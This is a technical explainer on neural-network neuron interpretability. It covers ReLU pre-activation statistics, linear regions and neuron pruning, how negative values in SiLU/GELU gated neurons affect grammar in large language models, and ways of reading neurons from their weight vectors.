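Suppose that a neuron's pre-activations over a dataset follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation s. As in the formula for GELU, Φ(a) is the share of a standard bell curve below a, and φ(a) is the curve's height at a. Then

share of inputs on which the neuron fires = Φ(m/s)

average activation = m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s)

The second formula comes from writing z as m + s·t, where t follows the standard curve, and averaging z over all inputs, counting it as zero where the neuron is silent. The m term contributes m times the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, and the s·t term contributes s·φ(m/s).

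| m | s | Share of inputs on which it fires | Average activation | Average when firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 0.53 |
| −10 | 10 | 15.9% | 0.833 | 5.25 |
| −1 | 2 | 30.9% | 0.396 | 1.28 |

The first two neurons are equally sparse, although the second has an average pre-activation ten times as far below zero, because sparsity determines only the ratio m/s. If the analyst also knows the average activation, the formulas give both m and s. For example, a neuron that fires on 15.9% of inputs and has an average activation of 0.833 has m = −10 and s = 10. The second neuron could also be the first with its weights and bias multiplied by ten. In that case, its influence depends on whether its output vector is smaller to match.

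The first and third neurons have the same average pre-activation, but the third has a wider spread and nearly five times the average activation. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (Fischer, René and colleagues, 2022) points out that a weighted sum transforms averages and spreads separately, while the activation function mixes them. ReLU therefore erases some information but also makes some easier to use. If two classes differ only in how widely a neuron's pre-activations vary, ReLU turns that into a difference in average activation, which a later weighted sum can use.

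Pre-activations plausibly follow a bell curve because each is a sum of many terms. If the weights are independent, as they are before training, the central limit theorem applies in wide layers. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so Fischer and colleagues tested the approximation on a small two-class problem. They predicted the output distributions of 50 ReLU networks from averages and covariances alone and compared them with the actual distributions. The discrepancies were larger after training and grew somewhat with depth, but they remained small.

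Fischer and colleagues made these predictions separately for each of the four clusters in their data. Pooling the data can make the approximation inaccurate, particularly for a neuron that detects something specific. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations average 2 on the 10% of inputs that contain a certain object and −3 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The pooled mean is m = −2.5 and the pooled standard deviation is s = 1.80, so the formulas predict that the neuron fires on 8.3% of inputs with an average activation of 0.068. The true figures are 9.9% and 0.201, so the predicted firing rate is nearly right, but the predicted average activation is only about a third of the true value.

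### Activation patterns and linear regions

Once an analyst knows which neurons are on, ReLU is no longer a source of nonlinearity. Each neuron either passes its pre-activation on unchanged or contributes zero, so the class scores are a linear function of the input. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, write this for any number of layers as

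score = W_L D_L W_(L−1) … D_1 W_0 x + constant

where the W's are the weight matrices. Each D is a diagonal matrix with 1 for every neuron in its layer that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off.

On x, the toy network's activation pattern is (off, on, on), so

logit A = (0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂) − (−x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5

logit B = −x₁ + x₂ − 0.5

On x′, neuron 3 is also off, so logit A is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and logit B is 0. The formulas for both inputs are exact, but raising x₂ lowers A's logit near x and raises it near x′.

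The set of inputs that share a pattern is a *linear region*. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but only six occur in the toy network, because neuron 1 fires only when x₁ > x₂ and neuron 3 only when x₂ > x₁ + 0.5, so the two never fire together. Sudjianto and colleagues work through a network with hidden layers of two and four neurons, in which 22 of the 64 conceivable patterns occur.

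Sudjianto and colleagues developed the method for settings such as home-loan risk, where a lender has to be able to explain a model's decisions. The coefficients for one applicant explain the model's decision exactly, but the same explanation may apply to very few other people. They found that in networks with far more parameters than they need, some regions contain a single training example. In the ordinary digit network that Lee and colleagues trained, all 10,000 test images were in different regions. Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge neighboring regions that have similar coefficients, which makes each explanation less exact but lets it cover more cases.

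Crossing into another region isn't always important. The output doesn't jump at the boundary, because the neuron that switches has an activation of zero there. Only the slope changes, by the neuron's input weights times its outgoing weight. When neuron 3 switches off, the coefficients of logit A go from (1.5, −0.5) to (0.5, 0.5). They lose (1, −1), which is neuron 3's input weights (−1, 1) times its weight of −1 toward A. If a neuron's outgoing weights are tiny, it can be right at its threshold and crossing it would still make little difference.

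### Neurons that never switch

Some neurons never switch between active and inactive on the data. Steinwart (2019), in *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations*, classifies neurons by comparing each neuron's threshold with the range of the data, in the simplest case of a single input number and one hidden layer.

| Behavior on the data | Steinwart's term | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
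| Sometimes on | Fully active | A bend in the function |
| Always on | Semi-active | A straight line |
| Always off | Inactive | Nothing |

After training, an engineer can remove the inactive neurons and merge all the semi-active ones, which are always on over the data, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line. The merged version is only guaranteed to match the original on the range of inputs where those neurons are on. Suppose the data run from 0 to 10 and two neurons contribute 2·ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(0.5x + 3). Both are on over that whole range, and together they equal 2.5x + 5. On a new input of −3, however, the first neuron is off, so the original pair gives 1.5 and the merged version gives −2.5.

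*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) notes that if a unit's inputs, weights and bias can't be negative, its pre-activation can't be either. ReLU then leaves the pre-activation unchanged, so K + 1 ReLU units can exactly replace any number of such units feeding K outputs, apart from rounding.

The same work gives the exact error that results from wrongly assuming a neuron is always on. The neuron then passes on z instead of zero, so with an outgoing weight o the error is −o·ReLU(−z). Making this mistake with neuron 1 lowers logit A by 2 on x but by only 0.2 on x′. The neuron's activation is zero on both inputs, so only the pre-activation reveals this tenfold difference.

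Engineers embed ReLU networks in optimization problems, for example to find the cheapest way to make aviation fuel. The solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every neuron that might be on or off, and each additional variable can make the problem much harder. In *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) accept small errors to simplify more neurons.

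Plate and colleagues run a sample of inputs through the network and look for neurons that stay in the same state, on or off, for at least 90% of the inputs. If a neuron is almost always off, they lower its bias until it never fires on the sample, then delete it. If it is almost always on, they raise its bias until it never switches off. In between, they merge neurons whose activations are nearly proportional to each other. They adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the average error from each change.

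A shift in bias may be no larger than 30% of the range of the neuron's pre-activations on the sample. Suppose two neurons each fire on 4% of the inputs, one with pre-activations from −8 to 1 and the other from −2 to 3. Silencing the first takes a shift of just over 1, which is within its limit of 2.7, so it is removed. The second is kept, although it fires just as rarely, because it needs a shift of 3 and its limit is 1.5. For a neuron that is almost always on, the required shift can't be calculated from its activations, because ReLU has replaced the lowest values with zero.

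On a standard test function with two inputs, the procedure reduced the number of linear regions by about 16% in ordinarily trained networks and 18% in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. For the ordinary networks, average solving time fell from 147 to 49 seconds. On a harder problem about turning biomass into gas, the solver couldn't finish with any of the five largest ordinary networks in two hours, but it finished with all five reduced versions in less than three minutes on average. In the aviation-fuel problem, solving times fell by about 40% to 50% for networks trained with the penalty.

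The number of regions can't fully explain the faster solving. In the two-input test, the networks trained with the penalty started with more regions than the ordinary ones (8,560 on average, compared with 6,717), yet the solver needed only 10 seconds for them. Reducing their regions saved no time unless the solver also received tighter limits on the pre-activations. The approximation can also make a problem infeasible. Two aviation-fuel problems had no feasible solution with the reduced networks, probably because small errors in the predicted quantities kept them from adding up to one, as the problems required. Plate and colleagues also caution that the results depend on which inputs they sample, which could be a serious limitation when a network has many inputs.

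Merging is different in networks that use the sigmoid, because the sigmoid has an inverse, so a neuron's activation determines its pre-activation. *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) uses the inverse in one of its merging methods. With ReLU, two neurons can have identical activations on a sample of inputs while one is much closer to firing on other inputs.

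### Can a discarded value be part of what a neuron represents?

One objection to studying negative pre-activations is that later layers never receive them, so they can't be part of what the neuron represents to the rest of the network. Khakzar and colleagues take a similar view and interpret a zero activation as meaning that the neuron's feature is missing from the input. They also prove that a silent neuron has a Shapley value of zero. The Shapley value is a neuron's average effect on the output when it is added to every combination of the other neurons in its layer.

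This is correct about what the network does with the current input, but a pre-activation also supports claims about the neuron's dispositions, meaning what it would do if something changed. On x′, a change of 0.07 in the input or an increase of 0.1 in the bias would bring neuron 1 to its threshold. On x, the bias would have to rise by 1. An analyst can test these claims by making the change, and they are true or false whether or not any later layer receives the pre-activation.

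Small weight changes matter because training consists of them, and they do switch neurons on and off. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that the activation patterns on a batch of inputs almost always determine how many independent directions the outputs can move in when the weights change very slightly. A neuron that is silent on the whole batch adds no directions. Neuron 1 is silent on both x and x′, so its input weights, bias and output vector could all change slightly without affecting either output. Its pre-activations show how much the input weights and bias can change before it fires.

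Khakzar and colleagues also found evidence that silent neurons in real networks can become active. They pruned the image network VGG-16 for 1,000 images, removing neurons while trying to keep its response the same. Removing a neuron changes the pre-activations in later layers, which can push silent neurons over their thresholds. With one greedy method, about 69% of the neurons in the final selection had originally been silent. Khakzar and colleagues regard such selections as artifacts that don't reflect how the original network handled the image, which is reasonable for their purpose. But the result also shows that the silent neurons were disposed to fire under some changes to the network, which could not be seen from their activations alone.

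It is weak evidence about neurons near their thresholds, though. Khakzar and colleagues designed the greedy method to keep silent neurons, and it removed 90% of the network, which is a large change. They also don't report whether the neurons that switched on were the ones with pre-activations closest to zero. A gentler pruning method still ended up with about 8% originally silent neurons.

A realistic input may not make the neuron fire even when the distance is very short. Moving along w may produce images that no camera would, or combinations of activations that earlier layers never generate. For ordinary inputs, it is better to compare the pre-activation with its spread over real data. A neuron at −0.1 is close to firing if its pre-activations typically vary by 1, but not if they vary by 0.01. The objection also applies only because ReLU outputs exactly zero, whereas smooth and gated neurons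 pass some negative values on to later layers.

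## Negative values in smooth and gated neurons

Most current language models use smooth or gated neurons, so negative pre-activations usually do affect what later layers receive. Yet researchers have kept some habits from ReLU networks. Gerstner and Schütze quote earlier interpretability work that treated GELU as "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, analyze the gate weights of gated neurons rather than the in weights because the gate's activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis. This shortcut is reasonable only if the negative values have little effect.

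### One activation, two pre-activations

As the pre-activation z decreases from zero, SiLU falls below zero and then rises back toward it, so two very different pre-activations can give almost the same activation. For example, the activation is −0.034 at z = −0.07 and −0.033 at z = −5. A small increase in z raises the activation at −0.07, where the slope of SiLU is 0.465, but slightly lowers it at −5, where the slope is −0.027. Ranking inputs by activation can therefore reverse their order by pre-activation, placing z = −5 (activation −0.033) above z = −1 (activation −0.269).

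Functions that fall in one place and rise in another are *non-monotonic*. GELU is also non-monotonic, with a shallower dip to about −0.17 near z = −0.75.

It isn't obvious that networks use the dip. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) had a computer search through combinations of simple functions, and chose z × σ(βz), which they named Swish. With β = 1, it is the same as SiLU. In an image network trained with this function, a large share of the pre-activations fell between −5 and 0, which Ramachandran and colleagues took as a sign that the dip matters. But a network can have pre-activations in that range without relying on the differences between them. Another function from the same search, max(z, σ(z)), has no dip and is never negative, yet it did almost as well. In one network, it classified 94.3% of a standard set of small images correctly, compared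 with 94.5% for Swish.

The dip might also help only during training. Elfwing and colleagues describe its bottom, where the slope is zero, as a "soft floor" that discourages large weights. Finding out whether a trained model uses its negative values requires removing them and checking what the model then does worse.

### Wasserstein neurons

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong and colleagues) did this for an unusual group of neurons. Most neurons' pre-activations roughly follow a bell curve over ordinary text, but a few have distributions with several peaks or a long, irregular tail. *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (Sawmya, Kong and colleagues, 2024) named these *Wasserstein neurons*, after the statistic used to identify them.

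To compute the statistic, an analyst records a neuron's pre-activations over a text and rescales them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sorts them, pairs each with the value at the same rank in a standard bell curve, and averages the gaps. A perfect bell curve scores 0, and a neuron that took only two values, each half the time, would score 0.54. In Llama-2-7B, Sawmya and colleagues show a randomly chosen neuron that scores 0.050 and a Wasserstein neuron that scores 0.524.

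Wasserstein neurons tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. *Mapping difficulty* measures this for pairs of inputs:

mapping difficulty = average of (gap between outputs / median output gap) ÷ (distance between inputs / largest input distance)

Here the "outputs" are pre-activations. If two inputs are a quarter as far apart as the most distant pair, and their pre-activations differ by three times the median gap, the pair contributes 3 ÷ 0.25 = 12.

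The two statistics mostly select the same neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues listed the top 1% of neurons by each statistic, and between 67% and 83% of the neurons on either list were on both. The overlap with lists based on skewness or heavy tails was much smaller, so a high Wasserstein score isn't just a sign of a lopsided distribution.

Sawmya and colleagues had already found that these neurons matter. Setting many of the input weights of the top 3% to zero in Llama-3-8B harmed the model much more than doing the same to a random 3%, but this didn't show what the neurons were doing. Kong and colleagues noticed that in models with smooth activation functions, the irregular part of the distribution lies mostly below zero. OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model, had less of this irregularity below zero.

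### Removing only the negative values

Kong and colleagues replaced the pre-activation z with max(z, 0) just before the activation function in about 1% of the neurons in each layer. They applied this change to the gate values in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, which all have gated neurons. Since SiLU(0) = 0, each chosen neuron contributes nothing when its gate value is negative and works as before when it is positive. For example, a neuron with a gate value of −1 and an in value of 2 would have an activation of 0 instead of −0.54.

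The first control made the same change to a random 1% of neurons. The second made it to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein scores, adding more until the model's perplexity had risen as much as it did with the Wasserstein neurons. This required changing 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. Matching perplexity matters because a model that has become worse at everything will also make more grammatical mistakes.

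Both grammar tests use pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of grammar. TSE has about 350,000 pairs and concentrates on three phenomena, including subject-verb agreement and words like "ever" that usually need a negative context. Eight other tests cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

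The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The last column averages the eight general tests.

| Model and neurons changed | BLiMP | TSE | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wasserstein 1% | −3.7 | −29.2 | −3.9 |
| Llama, matched 40% | +0.3 | +1.5 | −10.6 |
| Mistral, Wasserstein 1% | −5.4 | −30.0 | −1.0 |
| Mistral, matched 50% | −0.5 | +2.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen, Wasserstein 1% | −1.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
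| Qwen, matched 20% | −1.2 | −2.4 | −1.7 |

In Llama, removing the negative values of the Wasserstein neurons added about 4 points of error on the general tests, compared with about 11 for the matched control. On grammar, it added more error than the control did. Kong and colleagues call this a double dissociation, a term from the study of brain injuries for two kinds of damage that each impair an ability the other leaves intact. Changing a random 1% had almost no effect on any of the tests.

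The effect on grammar was large mainly on TSE, where Llama and Mistral fell from about 84% to 55%, close to guessing. On BLiMP, they lost only a few points. Qwen showed no double dissociation, because its Wasserstein neurons mattered more than the control neurons for grammar but also slightly more for the general tests.

Compared with the matched control, Llama became worse at predicting determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles, but not nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Early layers were the most sensitive. Changing only the first four layers raised the error on words like "ever" by about 20 points.

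### Is it the sign that matters?

Kong and colleagues also replaced SiLU with ReLU only for positive pre-activations. This had very little effect, so the exact curve above zero isn't important. But when they reversed the sign of SiLU's negative outputs in the top 2% of Wasserstein neurons, perplexity rose from 6.50 to 2,277.

The reversal keeps the size of each value the same. This makes it less likely that removing the negative values did harm only by upsetting the layer normalization that follows, which depends on the overall size of the residual stream. But reversing a value moves it twice as far as zeroing it does (−0.269 becomes 0.269 instead of 0), so some of the extra damage may come from the larger change. A model with a perplexity of 2,277 has also stopped working altogether, so the result is weak evidence about grammar in particular.

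Another useful control would be to replace each neuron's negative values with their average. This should do little harm if the neuron mostly makes a steady contribution when its gate is below zero, but nearly as much harm as zeroing the values if the differences among them matter.

### Two negative values that differ

One Wasserstein neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a GELU model without gates, shows how such differences could be useful. Kong and colleagues took 1,000 random pairs of tokens and looked for those that the neuron separated most, relative to how similar the inputs were. The top ten pairs were mostly function words, such as "for" and "the". In eight of the ten, both pre-activations were negative, so the neuron did not separate the tokens by sign.

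GELU preserves part of the difference between negative pre-activations. For example, it turns −0.7 into −0.169 and −3 into −0.004, whereas ReLU would turn both into zero, so later layers can use the difference. The output for −3 is close to that of a ReLU neuron that is "off", while the output for −0.7 is clearly nonzero.

At least 30% of the best-separated pairs had two negative values in every layer of Pythia 1.4B except the first. In Llama, pairs with one positive and one negative value were more common. Removing the negative values did more damage in Llama layers that had more pairs with two negative values, but Kong and colleagues treat this as only suggestive. Zeroing negative values erases the whole difference within a pair when both values are negative, but only part of it when one is positive, so the intervention itself could produce the correlation.

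### How far the result extends

These experiments cover about 1% of neurons, which Kong and colleagues selected by the shape of their pre-activation distributions. Those distributions are unusual mainly below zero, so cutting off the negative side removes more from these neurons than from neurons with a plain bell curve. The results are good evidence that some neurons use negative values for grammar, but the typical neuron may not.

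In the matched control, removing the negative values of the 40% of Llama's neurons with the lowest scores lowered performance on the general tests by 10.6 points. This suggests that negative values matter in more ordinary neurons too, though much less per neuron.

Positive values still carry more of the information. Zeroing the positive side of the Wasserstein neurons did more damage than zeroing the negative side. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that trained SwiGLU models get worse when large positive gate values are suppressed. The same paper introduces MemGLU, a gate function that peaks and then falls back to zero on both sides, as a counterexample to the claim that models need those large values, at least at the sizes it tests. A trained model can depend on part of an activation function that a model trained with a different function would not need. This also applies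 to negative values, since ReLU models have to learn grammar without passing any on.

### The same neurons during training

Pythia's developers published checkpoints, copies of the models saved at many points in training. Kong and colleagues took the neurons with the top 1% of final Wasserstein scores in the second MLP layer of each model and followed their scores through the earlier checkpoints. The scores rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens, by which time the highest-scoring neurons were already distinct from the rest. Some rise was bound to appear because Kong and colleagues chose the group by its final scores, but that doesn't explain why it came so early. Sawmya and colleagues had earlier reported that these neurons emerged in Pythia-1.4B at 10 to 20 billion tokens.

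The two studies report different patterns of weight change in Wasserstein neurons. Sawmya and colleagues found that these neurons didn't seem to receive more weight updates than others. Kong and colleagues compared the direction of each neuron's weights at checkpoints 10,000 steps apart and found that Wasserstein neurons changed more than average early in training, then stabilized sooner. Both findings could be right if the early and late differences roughly cancel over all of training.

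The neurons' scores rose along with the models' accuracy on TSE, but many things improve together during training. Kong and colleagues therefore also removed the negative values from the same 5% of neurons in Pythia 1.4B at each checkpoint. This caused more grammatical errors at later checkpoints, where the neurons' scores were higher.

Some increase in damage would be expected for any important group of neurons, because a model that hasn't learned grammar yet has little grammatical ability to lose. But in control tests on the same model, removing the negative values of random neurons, or of enough low-scoring neurons to match the rise in perplexity, showed little or no such increase. The model therefore seems to have come to rely on the targeted neurons in particular.

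### What a negative activation means in a gated neuron

In a gated neuron, a negative pre-activation differs from a negative activation. Kong and colleagues removed negative *gate* values, which can produce an activation of either sign, depending on the sign of the in value. A strongly negative *activation* almost always arises when the gate value is well above zero and the in value is negative. Their intervention leaves these cases unchanged.

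SiLU has no upper limit but never goes below about −0.28, so an in value of a given size can produce a much more negative activation when the gate value is positive. With a gate value of 4 and an in value of −3, the activation is 3.93 × (−3) = −11.8. With a negative gate value and an in value of 3, the activation can't go below about −0.84. A neuron at −11.8 is strongly active, since it subtracts nearly twelve copies of its output vector from the residual stream.

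Subtracting the output vector doesn't necessarily mean suppressing something. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron near the end of OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" by activating negatively, because its output vector points away from that word. They also point out that reversing the signs of both the in weights and the output vector leaves a gated neuron's behavior unchanged:

SiLU(g) × (−u) × (−output vector) = SiLU(g) × u × output vector

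The sign of the activation is therefore partly a convention, but the signs of the gate weights are fixed because SiLU acts differently on positive and negative gate values.

The sign of a neuron's activation can depend on the signs with which its weights are stored, as the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer shows. In Gerstner and Schütze's original study, its strong activations before words like "meanwhile" and "instead" are positive. In GLUScope, their later tool, they are negative. The neuron suppresses "again" in both cases because its output vector is also reversed. A statement such as "this neuron fires negatively before 'instead'" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives the direction of the output vector. The label "double-negative", for activations whose gate and in values are both below zero, depends on the stored signs too.

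### One unit or two?

A gated neuron can be strongly active in both directions, so an analyst could describe its positive and negative activations as two separate units. Cammarata, for instance, treats the signs separately when estimating how many neurons have one main function. This makes sense when the inputs that drive a neuron up are unrelated to those that drive it down. A list of such a neuron's highest activations would omit the inputs that drive it down, and a single description would have to combine both themes.

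But the two halves aren't independent. They write along the same output vector in opposite directions, and when the activations are strong they share a gate condition. The "when" neuron is easier to understand as one unit. Its gate opens when the residual stream doesn't already point toward "when". The neuron then promotes "when" if other time-related words seem likely, and suppresses it further if they don't. Splitting the neuron by sign would turn this rule into two and hide that they are opposites.

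For the "again" neuron, even two units are too few. GLUScope lists its examples under all four combinations of gate and in signs:

| Gate value | In value | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | The next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | No obvious pattern |
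| Negative | Negative | "Again" is often the next word, or a plausible one, as after "once" |

The clearest pattern is in the last row, which covers 17.34% of cases. The gate value there is slightly negative and the in value is also negative, so the activation is positive and the neuron adds "again". These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's overall extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, so lists of its highest and lowest activations would leave them out. An analysis that treated a negative gate as closed would also miss them. This is only one neuron, though, and Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies partly because they were easy to interpret.

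Splitting a neuron into a positive and a negative unit also affects how many neurons count as polysemantic. A neuron with a different theme for each sign counts as polysemantic when treated as one unit, but splitting it gives two units with one meaning each. A fair comparison between studies has to account for this. To check whether a neuron needs two descriptions, an analyst can write a description from the examples of one sign and test whether its opposite predicts the examples of the other sign. If it does, one description is enough.

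## Reading a neuron from its weights

A description built from a neuron's activations can miss behavior that the analyst's texts didn't trigger. The neuron's weights avoid this because they determine its response to every possible input to its layer. They are also exact, whereas an average activation is an estimate from a sample.

Reading a neuron's weights can be very fast. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of every neuron's weight vectors in less than a minute per model. Collecting each neuron's most extreme activations took about 25 hours for OLMo-7B alone.

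Neuroscientists can rarely do this because experiments on brains typically give no access to the connection weights, as Ostojic and Fusi (2023) note in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare the weights of an artificial network to the compiled instructions of a computer program, and find it surprising that researchers so seldom look at them. The exception was the first layer of image networks, where weights connect directly to color values, so an analyst can display them as a picture. In later layers the weights connect to other neurons, so they mean little until the analyst knows what those neurons represent.

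### Two readings of a weight vector

Transformers make this easier because all their neurons read from the same residual stream and add to it. An input weight vector w and the stream vector x can therefore be compared directly:

w·x = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Among stream vectors of a given length, the one that points along w produces the highest value, and one at right angles to w produces zero. Analysts therefore describe input weights as a direction that the neuron detects.

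The output vector can be read using the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector per token. The dot product of the output vector with a token's unembedding vector gives a score for that token. If nothing else intervened, this score would be the amount that one unit of activation adds to the token's logit. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, the output vector is (2, −1), and the unembedding vectors for "cat", "dog" and "sat" are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and −3, so an activation of 1.5 would promote "cat" and "dog" by adding 3 and 1.5 to their logits, and suppress "sat" by subtracting 4.5 from its logit.

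Both readings go back to work by Geva and colleagues. Avrahamy and colleagues report that this group described input weights as readers and output vectors as writers in 2021, and showed a year later that many output vectors promote a small set of related tokens. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues sorted GPT-2 neurons by the distribution of their token scores. Prediction neurons strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, suppression neurons strongly lower the scores of a few, and partition neurons raise the scores of one set of tokens and lower those of another.

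Few neurons have scores that distinctive. Gerstner and Schütze adapted the scheme to OLMo-7B with strict cutoffs, and it assigned a role to 2,735 of 352,256 neurons, or 0.8%. The prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in the final layers, where few or no later layers can change what a neuron adds.

### Rescaling a neuron without changing the network

The rescaling that makes raw pre-activations hard to compare between ReLU neurons does the same to weights and activations. For neuron 2 in the three-neuron network, a factor of 10 gives:

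| Quantity on x = (1, 2) | Neuron 2 | Rescaled neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) |
| Bias | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 1.5 | 15 |
| Output vector | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0) |
| Contribution to logits (A, B) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |

The contribution is the same on every input, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z) and the two factors of ten cancel. So neither an activation of 15 nor a weight of 5 is large or small in itself. Ostojic and Fusi represent each neuron as a point in a "connectivity space" whose axes are its input and output weights. The two versions of neuron 2 would be far apart in that space even though they make the same contribution.

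Rescaling a neuron can change how it compares with others. Per unit of activation, neuron 1 moves the gap between logits A and B by 3 and neuron 2 moves it by 1, so neuron 1 looks stronger. But if neuron 2's input weights are divided by 10 and its output vector is multiplied by 10, it moves the gap by 10 per unit of activation. A safer comparison multiplies each neuron's effect per unit of activation by the length of its input weights. This gives the change in the gap per unit of distance that the input moves along w while the neuron is on, which is 1.41 × 3 = 4.24 for neuron 1 and 0.71 × 1 = 0.71 for neuron 2, whatever the scaling. The equivalent fix for activations is to multiply each one by the length of the neuron's output vector.

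In practice, the scale is only partly arbitrary because training may favor one version. Many training procedures penalize the sum of squared weights, which is 1.5 for the original neuron 2 and 50.01 for the rescaled one.

Smooth activation functions break the scaling symmetry. SiLU(10) is almost exactly 10, while 10 × SiLU(1) is 7.31, so multiplying a gate weight vector by 10 changes what the neuron does, even if the output vector is divided by 10. The in value of a gated neuron, however, only multiplies the gate's output, so multiplying the in weights by any nonzero number and dividing the output vector by the same number leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. When that number is −1, both vectors change sign, which is the sign symmetry of gated neurons.

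Cosines between weight vectors avoid the problem of scale because they depend only on direction. Flipping the signs of both the in weights and the output vector leaves the cosine between them unchanged. But it reverses the sign of the cosine between the gate weights and the output vector, so only the magnitude of that cosine is meaningful.

### Comparing what a neuron reads with what it adds

Gerstner and Schütze classified neurons by these two cosines. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes. The counts below are for OLMo-7B.

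| Class | In weights and output vector | Gate weights and output vector | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned | 260 |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Not aligned | 122,347 |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned | 847 |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned | 12,483 |
| Proportional change | Neither | Aligned | 23,942 |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | Not aligned | 192,377 |

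An enrichment neuron adds more of the direction it detects. For example, one in OLMo-7B activates when the residual stream already points toward "review" and then promotes "review" further. Its strongest activations include one on the line break after an e-book's description, where reviews often follow. A depletion neuron removes the direction it detects. In the conditional classes, the gate depends on something else, so a neuron might strengthen "review" only when the next word is likely to be a verb. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and output share a direction, and the in value determines how much of it the neuron adds or subtracts.

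The 12 models came from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, and all use gated neurons. In each model, the median cosine between a neuron's in weights and its output vector was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons fell outside the orthogonal output class, with up to 50% doing so in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these were conditional enrichment neurons.

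The median shifts toward depletion in late layers, which doesn't mean that most late neurons belong to a depletion class. However, the 0.5 threshold misses a lot of alignment. The residual stream of OLMo-7B has 4,096 coordinates, so the cosine between two random directions in it has a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096 = 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 would be far beyond chance but still count as "neither". Consistent with this, Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons with both cosines near zero, and they suggest that even the orthogonal output neurons alter what they detect to some extent.

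The cosines almost never approach 1 or −1. A conditional enrichment neuron that promotes "well", for example after "Oh", has a cosine of 0.60 between its in weights and its output vector. This means 0.60² = 36% of the output vector's squared length lies along the in weights, so most of what the neuron adds is new. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that detects Ireland and adds Dublin. They propose that enrichment neurons add related concepts as an early step in recalling facts, and that depletion neurons remove what isn't needed to predict the next token. They hadn't yet tested either idea with ablations.

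The pattern may also be specific to gated models. Gurnee and colleagues had computed similar cosines for GPT-2, which has no gates. In that model, the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze would call depletion neurons were mostly in earlier layers.

A neuron's gate and in weights can detect different aspects of one concept even when they are nearly at right angles, as they are in most neurons. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. It makes a neuron more selective. With weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the neuron gives strong positive activations in only a quarter of the plane, compared with half the plane if both were (1, 0).

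Another example is a neuron in the orthogonal output class whose gate and in weights both detect words like "here". Its output promotes "there", most strongly after "here or". A person would call these concepts closely related, but the cosine between the in weights and the output vector is only 0.07. Gerstner and Schütze took their main examples from the last layers, so neurons in other layers may be harder to interpret.

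### Splitting one weight vector into several meanings

A list of top tokens is easiest to interpret when a neuron has one function. If several functions share a weight vector, their tokens mix and may not reach the top of the list. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE to separate the functions.

ROTATE relies on *kurtosis*, which measures how much a distribution is dominated by a few extreme values:

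kurtosis = average of ((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 0. If 10 out of 1,000 tokens have a score of 1 and the rest have 0, the kurtosis is about 95. If half have 1 and half have 0, it is −2. Avrahamy and colleagues expected vectors with a single meaning to have high kurtosis, because they should affect only a few related tokens. They checked this on output vectors that other researchers had linked to single concepts. The median vector in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

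ROTATE starts with a neuron's weight vector and uses gradient descent to rotate it toward higher kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. The result is a *vocabulary channel*. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stand out in that channel and starts again from the original vector to find a new one. It repeats this 50 times.

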